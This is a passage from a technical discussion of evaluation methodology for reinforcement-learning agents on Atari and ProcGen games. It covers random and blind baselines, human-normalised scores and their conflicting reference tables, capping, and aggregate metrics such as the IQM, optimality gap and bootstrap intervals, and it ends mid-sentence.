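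A policy that can't see the screen can still learn which actions usually earn reward, so it is a fairer baseline than random play for claims that an agent responds to what it sees. Cobbe and colleagues trained such a policy for each ProcGen game by hiding the observations. In CoinRun it scored 5, compared with 3.28 for Keshari's random player. In Dodgeball it scored 1.5, compared with 1.09 for Keshari's agents in sampled play. Those agents beat random play but were apparently no better than a blind player, although the two studies used different test conditions. *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a more careful procedure, training a blind agent ten times and averaging its scores at the end of training.

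It also matters how much practice a floor has had in the new game. Finding the best constant action means trying every action there, and a blind policy trained on the game has practised too. Both are reasonable floors for an agent that also practised on the game. In a zero-shot test, they rely on information the agent lacks, so an agent that fails to beat them may still have transferred something. Random play, doing nothing and random weights need no such information. For a zero-shot test, researchers can also choose a constant action from the training games and keep it fixed.

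### Testing whether a score is above the floor

An agent's average can exceed the floor by luck, so the comparison needs a statistical test. For each game, Keshari subtracted the floor from the average of the six runs and applied Welch's t-test, which allows the two averages to have different uncertainties. The agent's uncertainty comes from differences between runs, but the random player has no training runs, so its uncertainty comes from differences between episodes.

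In Heist, the standard errors were 0.21 for sampled play and 0.24 for random play. Together they give

√(0.21² + 0.24²) = 0.32,

so the measured difference of −0.27 is less than one standard error from zero.

Running many tests raises the chance of a false positive. If eight agents all play at random and each test has a 5% error rate, at least one will appear to differ from the floor about 34% of the time. Keshari used Holm's correction, which ranks the p-values from lowest to highest. To count as significant, the lowest must be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

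The correction can leave real effects unresolved. In BigFish, all six runs scored above the floor and their average was 2.6 standard errors above it, but the verdict was still "unclear". One network design averaged 1.22 and the other 4.42, so the combined scores varied widely. The verdict probably reflects too few runs of each design.

"Not distinguishable from random" is therefore a weaker statement than "equal to random". To show that two averages are practically equal, researchers must first decide how large a difference they would ignore, then rule out anything larger in either direction. Keshari set this margin at 10% of the floor or 0.25 points, whichever was greater, which comes to 0.315 in Heist. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.86 to +0.31, so the agent might complete nearly nine percentage points fewer levels than random play, or three percentage points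 more.

The equality test could not have passed in Heist with this much data. To pass, the measured difference plus about 1.65 standard errors must be smaller than the margin. The standard-error term alone is 0.53, which exceeds the margin, so even an agent that matched the floor exactly would have failed. More episodes of random play would help, but the agent's own standard error is also too large, so the test would need more training runs. Researchers who want to claim that an agent is no better than random should work out how many runs they need before they start training.

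## Putting different games on one scale

A professional player's average is 14.6 in Pong and 37,187.5 in Battle Zone, so raw scores from the two games can't sensibly go into one average. Researchers deal with this by fixing two points in every game, random play at 0 and a reference score at 1:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (reference − random).

In Assault, a shooting game, random play averages 222.4 points. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, use 742.0 as the human score. An agent that scores 700 therefore gets

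(700 − 222.4) / (742.0 − 222.4) = 477.6 / 519.6 = 0.92.

The agent's score is 92% of the way from random play to the human score. That doesn't mean the agent is 92% as skilled, since the last points may be the hardest to earn, and a normalised score of 0.5 may take different ability in Assault than in Pong. Normalising doesn't change how agents rank within one game, as long as the reference is above random play, but the choice of reference determines how much a point in each game counts when comparing across games.

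### Where Atari's human scores come from

The usual human reference comes from one professional games tester, who played for Mnih and colleagues' 2015 paper on DQN. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each with the sound off. "Human level" on this scale means that tester's average score. This is a higher bar than Bellemare and colleagues' beginner, but with only one player, we can't tell how much scores would vary between testers.

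Before the ALE had sticky actions, researchers varied the starting position to catch agents that had memorised a sequence of moves. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) used two such tests. With "no-op starts", the game runs for a short, random time before the agent may act, and the episode lasts up to five minutes. With "human starts", the agent takes over at one of 100 positions from a professional's game. The episode can last up to 30 minutes, including the professional's play, but only points the agent earns count towards its score.

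Random agents and people score differently under the two conditions, so each condition has its own reference table. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) uses the human-starts table. *Rainbow* (2017), which combines several improvements to DQN in one agent, reports results for the two conditions separately.

A third set of human scores is in use. Lu and colleagues give a human score of 742.0 for Assault and credit it to Mnih and colleagues. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) takes its scores from the same paper but gives 1,496.4. For the 26 games on both lists, the random scores all match, but 18 of the human scores differ by more than rounding. Someone probably measured human play again for those games. A longer time limit can't explain all the changes. It might explain why the human score in Seaquest rose from 20,182 to 42,055, but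 the one in Ms. Pac-Man fell from 15,693 to 6,952.

The table shows what an Assault score of 700 becomes with each set of references.

| Source of the references | Random | Human | Normalised score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lu and colleagues | 222.4 | 742.0 | 0.92 |
| van Hasselt and colleagues, no-op starts | 222.4 | 1,496.4 | 0.37 |
| Nair and colleagues, human starts | 166.9 | 628.9 | 1.15 |
| Random from no-op starts, human from human starts | 222.4 | 628.9 | 1.17 |

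A paper could report the same 700 points as slightly better than a human or as little more than a third of the way to human performance. The last row mistakenly combines two test conditions, which is easy to do when copying numbers from several papers.

Real results have moved this much too. DQN's raw scores in Assault were nearly the same from no-op starts (3,358.6) and human starts (3,332.3), but its normalised scores were 2.46 and 6.85. Nearly all of that difference comes from the reference scores used for normalisation.

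In Tutankham, by contrast, DQN played worse from human starts. Its raw score fell from 186.7 with no-op starts to 32.4, while the human score fell only from 167.6 to 138.3. Over 49 games, van Hasselt and colleagues report a median DQN score of 93.5% of the human level from no-op starts and 47.5% from human starts. Readers can't tell from the normalised figures alone whether the play or the scale changed, so papers need to print the raw scores and both reference scores for every game.

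Later changes to the tests have made the old reference scores less suitable. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) tests agents with sticky actions and the full set of actions. It also averages the last three evaluations in training, whereas earlier researchers often chose the best checkpoint. Mnih and colleagues' human tester played before sticky actions were introduced, and nobody knows how much sticky actions would have lowered a person's scores.

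### Human records

Beating a person who has practiced a game for two hours is weak evidence that an agent is superhuman. In 2019 Marin Toromanoff and colleagues proposed comparing agents with human world records instead, and argued that earlier claims of superhuman play might not be accurate.

Boxing shows how much the score can depend on the reference. DQN averaged 71.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the tester and 0.1 for random play, so its human-normalised score is 17.1. A match ends in a knockout at 100 points, which is the highest possible score. If that maximum replaces the tester's score as the reference, DQN's normalised score is only 0.72. DQN clearly beat this tester, but that doesn't mean it plays better than any person could. Similarly, Agent57's success on all 57 games meant beating an average human score, not the human record.

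A record is the best of many attempts by many players, while an agent's score is usually an average, so best-of-n selection favors the human. Some record-holders also played for hours, and an agent whose test stops after five or 30 minutes may not have time to match them. Records are a good check on claims that an agent is "superhuman", but they are less useful in a zero-shot test on a new game, where most agents would score within a few hundredths of zero.

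### Trained agents as the reference

Many researchers set 1 at the score of a trained agent, because an agent's score is easier to reproduce than a person's. If the reference is DQN, a score of 1 means matching a network that practised that one game for 200 million frames, or about 930 hours. But researchers use several different DQN scores. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use results that Castro and colleagues published in 2018, where DQN scores 1,525.2 in Assault. The earlier DQN scored 3,358.6 in the same game. An agent with 700 points gets 0.37 if the reference is the 2018 score and 0.15 if it is the earlier one.

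Rainbow is usually a stronger reference. It scored 14,198.5 in Assault from no-op starts, so 700 points would normalize to 0.03. But its scores depend on how long it trained. Kim and colleagues trained their own Rainbow agent for 2 million steps on each of five games and used its final scores as the reference. In Surround, one of the five games, it averaged −7.8, compared with −10.0 for random play, so an agent with a normalized score of 1 there still loses, but by 2.2 points less than random play.

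These five are the far games in Kim and colleagues' Atari Pre-training Benchmark, which tests networks on familiar, near and far games. The reference for the familiar and near games is DQN, so a score of 0.4 on a far game and 0.2 on a near one doesn't show that the agent did better on the far game.

The same problem arises between papers when one uses DQN and another uses people. An agent that exactly matches Kim and colleagues' DQN scores 1 in both Breakout and Frostbite on the DQN scale. On the human scale, with Lu and colleagues' references, it scores 3.28 in Breakout and 0.07 in Frostbite. No single factor converts one scale into the other, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent C matches DQN in Breakout and plays randomly in Frostbite. Agent D plays randomly in Breakout, but in Frostbite it gets twice as far above random play as DQN does. The averages are:

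| Agent | DQN scale | Human scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| C | 0.50 | 1.64 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Researchers can compare such papers only by rescaling the raw scores from both with the same references. Even then, the comparison is valid only if the agents were tested under similar conditions.

For a claim about transfer, the most informative reference is often a specialist trained on the held-out game. If the specialist trained until it stopped improving, the normalised score shows how much of the achievable performance the transferred agent reached. If the specialist is the from-scratch control, with the same adaptation budget, a score above 1 means pre-training helped. The second comparison is closer to the question most transfer papers address, but a control that has barely learned anything is a poor choice for the top of the scale.

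Some papers don't subtract the random-play score and instead divide by a baseline agent's score. *Turning Sand to Gold* (Fiskus and Shaham, 2025) reports reward ratios up to 2,427% higher when a term is added to an agent's training objective. In Kung-Fu Master, the unmodified DQN agent scored 6.0 during training and the modified one scored 2,920, which is 487 times as high. But random play scores 258.5 in the usual table, so the unmodified agent had probably learned nothing useful, and almost any progress would have produced a huge ratio. On the human scale, the gain is real but much less dramatic, at 0.13.

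### When the scale breaks

The formula assumes that the reference plays clearly better than random. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, DQN does not meet this condition in several of the 50 familiar games.

| Game | Random | DQN | DQN minus random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Elevator Action | 4,387.0 | 439.8 | −3,947.2 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | −16.0 | −40.9 |
| Asteroids | 719.1 | 698.4 | −20.7 |
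| Bowling | 23.1 | 30.1 | 7.0 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568.0 | 3,654.4 | 86.4 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, random play and DQN both score zero, so the formula divides by zero and gives no normalised score. Giving every agent a 0 there would hide the difference between an agent that found the first key and one that stood still. The human tester scored 4,366.7, so normalising by the human score would work.

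In Elevator Action, random play scores ten times as much as DQN, so the usual formula gives agents a higher scaled score for playing worse. Kim and colleagues avoid this by setting the larger of the two scores to 1 and the smaller to 0. The next table shows both versions. The agent that scored 3,014.3 had a network pre-trained as a decision transformer.

| Score in Elevator Action | Usual formula | Larger score set to 1 |
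|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.11 | −0.11 |
| 439.8 (DQN) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3,014.3 (pre-trained agent) | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 4,387.0 (random play) | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Setting the larger score to 1 is an improvement because higher normalised scores still mean better play. But when random play outscores DQN, this puts random play at 1 and DQN at 0. A reader would take 0.65 to mean that the agent got 65% of the way from random play to DQN, when it did worse than random play. The same reversal affects Private Eye and Asteroids. It would be clearer to use a different reference in these games, or to leave them out of the normalised results and print their raw scores.

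Human references can fail in this way too. In Nair and colleagues' human-starts table for Video Pinball, the professional scored 15,641, below random play's 20,452, while Gorila, their distributed version of DQN, scored 112,093. The formula as written gives Gorila a normalized score of −19, although it far outscored both. Nair and colleagues list the score as +19, apparently by ignoring the sign of the denominator, and leave the game out of their main chart.

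### Narrow scales magnify noise

A reference score only slightly above random play causes a less obvious problem, because it magnifies errors in an agent's average score. In Time Pilot, DQN scores only 86.4 points above random play, so with DQN as the reference, an error of 86 points in an agent's average shifts its normalised score by about 1. The human score in van Hasselt and colleagues' table is 2,357 points above random play, so with that reference the same error shifts the normalised score by 0.04.

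The floor and the reference are measured averages too, with errors of their own. Let x be the normalised score, and let a, r and h be the standard errors of the agent's, random and reference scores. If these errors are independent and small compared with the distance between reference and random, the standard error of x is about

√(a² + (1 − x)²r² + x²h²) / (reference − random).

One agent in the benchmark scored 42.9 in Bowling. Suppose all three averages have a standard error of one point. On the DQN scale, the agent scores 2.83 with a standard error of 0.50. On the human scale, where the tester's score of 154.8 counts as 1, it scores 0.15 with a standard error of 0.01. The raw measurements are equally precise, but in an average over many games, Bowling would contribute 50 times as much noise on the DQN scale as on the human scale.

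Double Dunk, a basketball game, is even more extreme. From human starts, random play scores −16.0 and the professional −14.4, a distance of 1.6 points. DQN scored −21.6, which normalises to −3.5. A tuned version of Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues' improved algorithm, scored −0.3, which normalises to 9.8. From no-op starts, the distance is 3.1 points. Van Hasselt and colleagues list DQN's score from these starts as −18.07, and Nair and colleagues round it to −18.1, which changes the normalised score from 0.171 to 0.161.

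A narrow scale can also make a modest result look impressive. After a little practice, one pre-trained agent in the benchmark scored 2,568 in Private Eye. That is 63.2 on Kim and colleagues' scale, which is only 40.9 points wide in that game, but 0.04 on the human scale. The agent found something DQN had missed, but it was still far from playing the game well.

Before looking at any agent's results, researchers can set a minimum distance between the floor and the reference, for example ten times their combined standard error, and find another reference for games that fall short. Lee and colleagues kept only games on which DQN clearly beat random play, which has the same benefit.

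### Capping at 1

Some researchers cap normalised scores at 1. This keeps a 17 in Boxing from outweighing failures in a dozen other games. Capping works well for measuring how close an agent comes to human level across a whole set of games, but poorly for judging which of two strong agents is better.

Nair and colleagues' results from no-op starts show how much information a cap can remove. DQN and Gorila both scored above 1 in 19 of the 49 games, so capping scores at 1 would make them tie in all 19. DQN scored 5.98 to Gorila's 1.93 in Star Gunner, and 1.01 to Gorila's 3.01 in Time Pilot. A cap would hide both differences. It would also hide the drop if a change in training lowered an agent's score from 5.98 to 1.93.

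The effect of capping scores depends on the reference score. If the top of the scale in Boxing is the tester's 4.3, an agent that narrowly wins gets the same score as one that wins every match by a knockout. A cap would rarely matter if the top were a record score. On a reversed scale, a cap can be seriously misleading, since random play in Elevator Action would get the highest possible score.

Researchers also have to decide whether to cap scores before or after averaging training runs. If one run scores 0 and another scores 2, their average is 1, and a cap at 1 doesn't change it, so the agent appears to have reached the reference. Capping each run first gives 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5, which reflects the failed run. Capping first is better for claims about reliability, but either method is acceptable if the paper states which it used and also reports the uncapped scores. A cap at 1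 doesn't limit scores far below the floor, which can distort an average as badly as very high scores.

### Games with no reference

A newly written game has no table of human scores and no published DQN score. If the game has a natural maximum, such as 21 points in Pong or a fixed number of levels, that maximum can serve as the top of the scale. It takes no extra work to obtain and never changes, but it may be far beyond what any player can reach.

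Otherwise, researchers have to measure a reference themselves. If the reference is human, they need several players, the same time limit and starting positions as the agent, and a record of how much practice each person had. ARC Prize's ten testers per game are a better model than Atari's single professional. If the reference is a trained specialist agent, the paper should state its algorithm and amount of training. Kim and colleagues trained their Rainbow agent for 2 million steps in each far game, while the agents they tested by online practice had 50,000. A score of 1 in that test would therefore mean matching an agent that had practised 40 times as long.

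The best score among the agents in the paper is a bad substitute for a reference score, because adding a stronger agent later would lower the other agents' scaled scores, and the best score probably includes some luck. If no suitable reference is available, the raw score next to the random floor is enough to show whether the agent learned anything in that game, but it can't be averaged with scores from other games.

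## Combining games into one number

Once every game is on the same scale, researchers usually combine an agent's scores into a single number. They can do this in several ways, and two papers that use different methods can rank the same agents in opposite orders from the same scores.

### Two agents, four rankings

The table shows normalised scores for two invented agents on four held-out games, with three training runs per agent.

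| Game | E, runs | E, average | F, runs | F, average |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Quarry | 3.0, 3.2, 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Lagoon | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Tundra | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Meadow | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 |

Four common metrics split evenly on which agent is better.

| Metric | E | F | Better |
|---|---:|---:|---|
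| Mean | 1.05 | 0.55 | E |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.45 | E |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | 0.50 | 0.60 | F |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.45 | F |

In the formulas below, M is the number of games, N is the number of runs per game, and x is the normalised score of one run in one game.

The **mean** is Σx / MN. E has the higher mean because of Quarry. On the other three games, F would lead by 0.43 to 0.33.

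The **median** is the middle value of the M game averages, or the average of the two middle values if M is even. E's two middle values are 0.4 and 0.6, so its median is 0.5. F's median is 0.45 because one failed run in Lagoon and one in Tundra lowered its averages in those games. E's median would be the same whether it scored 1 or 100 in Quarry.

The **interquartile mean (IQM)** is the average of the scores left after removing the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of all MN scores. Here, that means dropping the three lowest and three highest scores and averaging the other six. F's two failed runs are dropped, so they don't lower its IQM. E loses every run from Quarry and Meadow, so its IQM describes only Lagoon and Tundra.

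The **optimality gap** is Σ max(γ − x, 0) / MN, where γ is the target, usually 1. A run that exceeds the target has a shortfall of zero, so E's 3.2 in Quarry counts the same as a 1 would.

Two other summaries keep more of the detail. A performance profile is a curve that shows, for every score τ, the share of runs that scored higher:

profile(τ) = (number of scores above τ) / MN.

F has more runs than E above 0 (83% against 75%) and above 0.5 (58% against 42%), but 25% of E's runs score above 1 and none of F's do. The curves cross at a score of 0.8. If one agent's curve were never below the other's, the mean, IQM and optimality gap could not favour the other agent, so these measures can disagree only when the curves cross. When no score is negative, the whole area under the curve equals the mean, and the area to the left of 1 equals 1 minus the optimality gap.

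The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one agent beats a random run of the other in the same game, averaged over games. With N runs of each agent, it is

P(E > F) = (1/M) Σ (wins + ½ ties) / N²,

where the sum is over games and each game compares all N² pairs of runs. E wins every pair in Quarry, two-thirds in Lagoon, one-third in Tundra and none in Meadow, so the probability is exactly 0.5. This metric has an advantage that matters after the problems with reference scores in the previous section: it never compares one game's points with another's, so it needs no normalisation. It also takes no account of how large each win is.

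### The study behind current practice

Researchers once reported mostly means and medians across games. Bellemare and colleagues used both in 2012, and later Atari papers usually preferred the median because one game could dominate the mean. Most of today's practice comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), which measured how much these numbers vary when the same experiment is repeated.

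The study used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets 100,000 steps of practice per game, or two to three hours of play. Most published results on the benchmark came from three or five runs. The researchers trained five algorithms 100 times on every game and scored each trained agent over 100 episodes. With a sixth variant and a second batch of 100 runs per game for one algorithm, the study took 18,200 training runs and 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time.

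They then drew small sets of runs from the 100, treating each set as a separate paper, and computed the median for each. They did this 100,000 times. The medians varied so much that the published ranking of some algorithms could easily have been different. For example, the data suggest that DER, a version of Rainbow tuned to learn from little play, may be better than its rival OTR, although the published medians ranked OTR higher.

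The median was also biased, meaning it was wrong on average and not just unstable. For example, suppose an agent always scores 0.4 in one game and 1.0 in another, and scores 0 or 1 with equal probability in a third. Its true averages are 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.5. With a single run per game, the median is 0.4 half the time and 1.0 the other half, which averages 0.7.

In the Atari data, the bias went up for some algorithms and down for others. For SPR, one of the stronger algorithms, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over a competitor. With 3 runs, the difference was 0.05 for the median and only 0.006 for the IQM.

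Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the median needs 50 to 100 runs per game to be precise enough to be useful. They also compared the agent SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a known percentage. The median needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement reliably and 100 runs to detect a 10% one. Even with 100 runs and no improvement, the two medians could differ by 20%. The interquartile mean (IQM) detected the same improvements with far fewer runs, because it averages the middle half of all the scores, while the median depends on the size of the scores in only one or two games.

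They therefore recommended reporting the IQM with an interval, adding the optimality gap and the probability of improvement, and plotting performance profiles. The UCB-DrAC paper had claimed that its method beats another method, PLR, but on ProcGen they found only a 40–50% probability that it improves on PLR.

### Resampling the runs

The interval comes from a stratified bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would change with new training runs on the same games. Ma, Nabati and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces*, describe the procedure for 56 Atari games with three runs each:

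1. In each game, draw three runs at random from the three available. The same run can come up more than once.
2. Compute the IQM, or another metric, from the resulting 168 scores.
3. Repeat both steps 50,000 times.
4. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

The word "stratified" refers to drawing separately within each game, so that every game always contributes three scores.

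To test the method, Agarwal and colleagues drew 10,000 small sets of runs from 200 runs of DER and counted how often the 95% interval contained the value computed from all 200. Five to ten runs per game were enough for the intervals for the mean, median and IQM to contain that value about 95% of the time. Intervals for a single game's average needed at least 20 to 30 runs. With three runs, even the intervals for the combined scores were too narrow.

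Part of the reason is that resampling N runs gives an estimate of the variance of their average that is too small, only (N − 1)/N of the true variance, or 2/3 for three runs. For a mean over many games, three runs therefore give an interval about 18% too narrow, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about 89% of the time. This coverage rises to about 92% with five runs and 94% with ten.

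An interval for the difference between two agents' scores is a better test than the common check of whether their separate intervals overlap. With five runs, the interval for SPR's median score minus that of DrQ, another algorithm in the study, ran from −0.09 to 0.18, so it was unclear which was better.

In a zero-shot test, one trained network plays all the held-out games, so a network that turned out well may do better in all of them. Resampling runs separately within each game ignores this correlation and makes the confidence interval too narrow. Atari 100k doesn't have this problem because researchers train a separate network for each game, so a lucky run in Pong doesn't affect the Breakout score.

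Suppose a laboratory trains five networks and tests each on ten games, and luck in training shifts all of a network's scores up or down together by about 0.1. The standard error of the mean is then 0.1/√5, or 0.045. Resampling scores separately within each game treats the 50 scores as independent and gives 0.1/√50, or 0.014, which is too low. Resampling whole networks avoids this error because it keeps each network's scores together. If the laboratory pre-trained only once and repeated only the fine-tuning, no resampling method can recover the uncertainty from pre-training.

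All these intervals also treat the list of games as fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of games, which the next section covers.

### Still the standard in 2026

These metrics remain standard. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports human-normalised IQMs with 95% intervals. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, add a performance profile and a full table of games. Their agent, which averages the estimates of five networks, had an IQM of 0.96 on Atari 100k, compared with 0.84 for the single-network agent it builds on. It outscored that agent in 15 of the 26 games, a more modest result than the IQMs alone might suggest.

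The ranking of published agents also depends on the metric. Ma and colleagues compared IMPALA with a version that chooses several actions at once. The figures in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Metric | IMPALA | IMPALA with several actions at once |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | 16.55 (16.07–17.07) | 18.01 (17.88–18.15) |
| Median | 2.33 (2.30–2.37) | 2.36 (2.22–2.45) |
| IQM | 3.17 (3.08–3.23) | 2.69 (2.66–2.71) |

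The medians are too close to separate the agents. The second agent has a higher mean but a lower IQM, and the agents' intervals are far from overlapping on both measures. With only three runs, the intervals are somewhat too narrow, but more runs would probably not make the mean and IQM agree. The second agent seems to have done better in games with very high normalised scores and worse in games in the middle of the range.

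### What the IQM drops on held-out games

Agarwal and colleagues recommended the IQM for comparing algorithms that train on every game in the test. On held-out games, an agent may transfer to a few games and fail on the rest, and the games with the highest and lowest scores may matter most. The table shows four invented agents on eight held-out games. For simplicity, each agent scores the same on every run of a game.

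| Agent's results | Mean | Median | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 in all eight games | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 in two games, 0 in six | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 in six games, 0 in two | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 in all eight games | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The second agent matches the reference in two games it has never played, yet its IQM is the same as that of an agent that learned nothing useful. This can happen whenever an agent transfers to a quarter of the games or fewer. The third agent fails completely in a quarter of the games, yet its IQM is the same as if it had never failed. The median has both problems to a greater degree, since successes or failures in nearly half the games can leave it unchanged.

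*Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that on Atari 100k the IQM mostly removes whole games, rather than the outlier runs that trimming is usually said to remove. Scores differ so much more between games than between runs that almost all five runs of a game tend to fall in the same quarter. The paper argues that this gives researchers little reason to improve an agent's worst games.

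In an example with real held-out games, Kim and colleagues' Atari Pre-training Benchmark tested pre-trained networks on ten near games after 50,000 steps of practice in each. A network pre-trained with SPR, a method related to the algorithm above, had an IQM of 0.166, and one pre-trained with another method, ATC, had 0.133. In Venture, a game of exploring rooms for treasure, the ATC network averaged 35.3 points, close to DQN's 39.1, while the SPR network scored zero. The mean of the normalised scores in the published table is 0.25 for ATC and 0.21 for SPR, which reverses the ranking.

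SPR was ahead in six of the ten games, so the IQM's ranking is reasonable too. ATC's success in Venture may also have come from one lucky run out of three, which would strengthen the case for trimming. Kim and colleagues report only the average of the three runs, so readers can't check this.

Trimming can also hide unreliable training, because an interquartile mean may leave out the runs that failed badly. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes rare but disastrous failures of DQN in nearly every environment tested, including agents that learned to jump off a cliff immediately.

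Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, report a similar case in a study of how well agents explore. One version of their method collapsed in some runs of the two hardest mazes. For the share of each environment explored, it ranked second of seven methods by IQM but fifth by median. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to these collapses, but their table of 13 environments shows that only one of the two mazes affected it. Every method scored below its own median in the harder maze, so even a collapse there couldn't change the median. In the other maze, the collapse moved the method's score from above the middle of its 13 scores to below it. With a normal result in that maze, the method would have ranked second by median as well.

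Researchers who use modified games also have to decide how much weight each game gets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* averages scores across each game's modifications before computing the IQM, so games with more modifications don't count for more.

### The optimality gap can exceed 1

The optimality gap avoids both problems in the table of eight games because it rises with each failure and falls with each success. Like a cap at 1, it can't distinguish two agents that are both far above the reference, but few agents score that high on held-out games.

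The weakness of this measure is that it puts no limit on how much a low score can add to the shortfall. A score of 0 adds 1, and a score below the random floor adds more. Two of the 50 training games in Kim and colleagues' benchmark show how much this can matter. The agent is CQL-D, a network pre-trained with a variant of CQL and then given new final layers trained on recordings of each game. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores.

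| Game | Random | DQN | CQL-D | Normalised | Shortfall from 1 | Share of the 50-game gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skiing | −17,098.1 | −15,824.6 | −29,970.8 | −10.1 | 11.1 | 0.222 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | −16.0 | −451.7 | −10.7 | 11.7 | 0.233 |

The benchmark gives CQL-D a gap of 1.09, and these two games supply about 0.46 of it. Random play has a gap of 1 in any game where it scores below the reference, so 1.09 seems to mean that CQL-D is worse than random overall. Its IQM of 0.32 suggests that it typically gets about a third of the way from random play to DQN. Over the other 48 games, its average gap is 0.66. (The published table doesn't help readers notice the problem, because its row of gaps gives random play a 0 and DQN a 1, which is roughly the reverse of the correct values.)

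Computing the gap from the averages in the table gives about 1.04 instead of 1.09, probably because the researchers computed the shortfall for each run before averaging. Like capping each run first, this gives less credit for uneven results.

Both extreme scores come from narrow scales like those in the previous section. On the human scale, CQL-D's result in Private Eye would be about −0.01. Random play beats DQN in that game, so the scale is reversed, and the score also depends on how researchers handle the reversal. Kim and colleagues' method gives −10.7, while the ordinary formula would give +11.7 and add nothing to the gap. The formula in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, which uses the absolute value of the denominator, would give −11.7.

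Skiing has little effect on the ranking because all 12 networks scored about −10 there, which adds between 0.21 and 0.22 to each gap. Private Eye changes the ranking. A network pre-trained with the SiamMAE method has a gap of 1.00, slightly better than CQL-D's 1.09, but a much lower IQM, 0.22 compared with 0.32. SiamMAE scored above both reference points in Private Eye. Without that game, the gaps would be about 0.87 for CQL-D and 1.02 for SiamMAE.

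The simplest fix is to raise negative normalised scores to 0 before computing the gap, which keeps the gap between 0 and 1 when the target is 1. This also hides games where the agent plays worse than random, so a paper that does this should list them separately. Choosing a reference well above the floor, as the previous section recommends, deals with the cause.

### Which metric for which claim

A paper about transfer usually makes one of a few claims, and each one calls for a different metric.

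| Question about held-out games | Metric |
|---|---|
| Does earlier training help? | Probability of improvement over the from-scratch control |
| How many games does the agent transfer to? | Number of games clearly above the random floor, plus a performance profile |
| How well does it do in a typical game? | IQM, with the median as a check |
| How close does it come to a specialist? | Optimality gap, with the specialist's score set to 1 |
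| What does it gain overall, including rare large successes? | Mean |
| How bad are its worst results? | Mean of the lowest quarter of runs |

The probability of improvement fits most transfer claims best because it compares an agent with its control, as those claims do, and doesn't depend on a reference score. Agarwal and colleagues call an improvement statistically significant if the whole 95% interval lies above 0.5. But the metric averages over games, so a probability of 0.75 could mean that the pre-trained agent always wins in three-quarters of the games and always loses in the rest, or that it wins three-quarters of the comparisons in every game. Pre-training harms the agent in some games in the first case, but gives it a moderate advantage in every game in the second.

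Agarwal and colleagues suggest measuring progress on the hardest tasks with the mean of the lowest quarter of runs. The mean of the highest quarter would be just as useful for measuring transfer, since it would show the successes that the IQM removes.

Researchers should choose the main metric before they see the results. With six metrics to choose from, an agent that is no better than its control has a good chance of leading on at least one. Researchers should also report near and far games separately, because a combined interquartile mean (IQM) may discard most of the far games for low scores and some of the near games for high scores.

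A paper should report the score for each game alongside any combined score. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of learning from recorded behaviour, using both the IQM and the optimality gap. ACT, a method that predicts short sequences of actions, came first overall on the robotics and movement tasks, but other methods beat it in several groups of those tasks, including one group of mazes. Someone who used the overall ranking to choose a method for those mazes would have chosen poorly. The paper reports the score for every set of recordings, so readers can check the tasks they care about.

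Besides the raw and reference scores recommended in the previous section, the table should list every run separately and include the from-scratch control. Readers can then compute a different metric or check whether a result like ATC's in Venture came from one run or all three. Large benchmarks may need a data file for this, but a table for five or ten held-out games can fit on one page.

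## How far a result depends on the games chosen

Suppose an agent averages 0.60 on five held-out games, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 0.65 from the stratified bootstrap, the method Agarwal and colleagues recommend. The interval reflects only how much the average might vary if the agent were retrained and tested again on the same five games. A claim of generalisation is about untested games, and the agent's average on five of those might be very different.

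*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports nearly identical results from three runs of one model with different random seeds. Standard deviations were below half a point out of 100 on all five tasks measured. The paper warns against using this stability to compare models, because every run used the same questions and the choice of questions is the main source of uncertainty.

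### Variation between games and between runs

An agent's average over M games, with N runs in each, has a variance of

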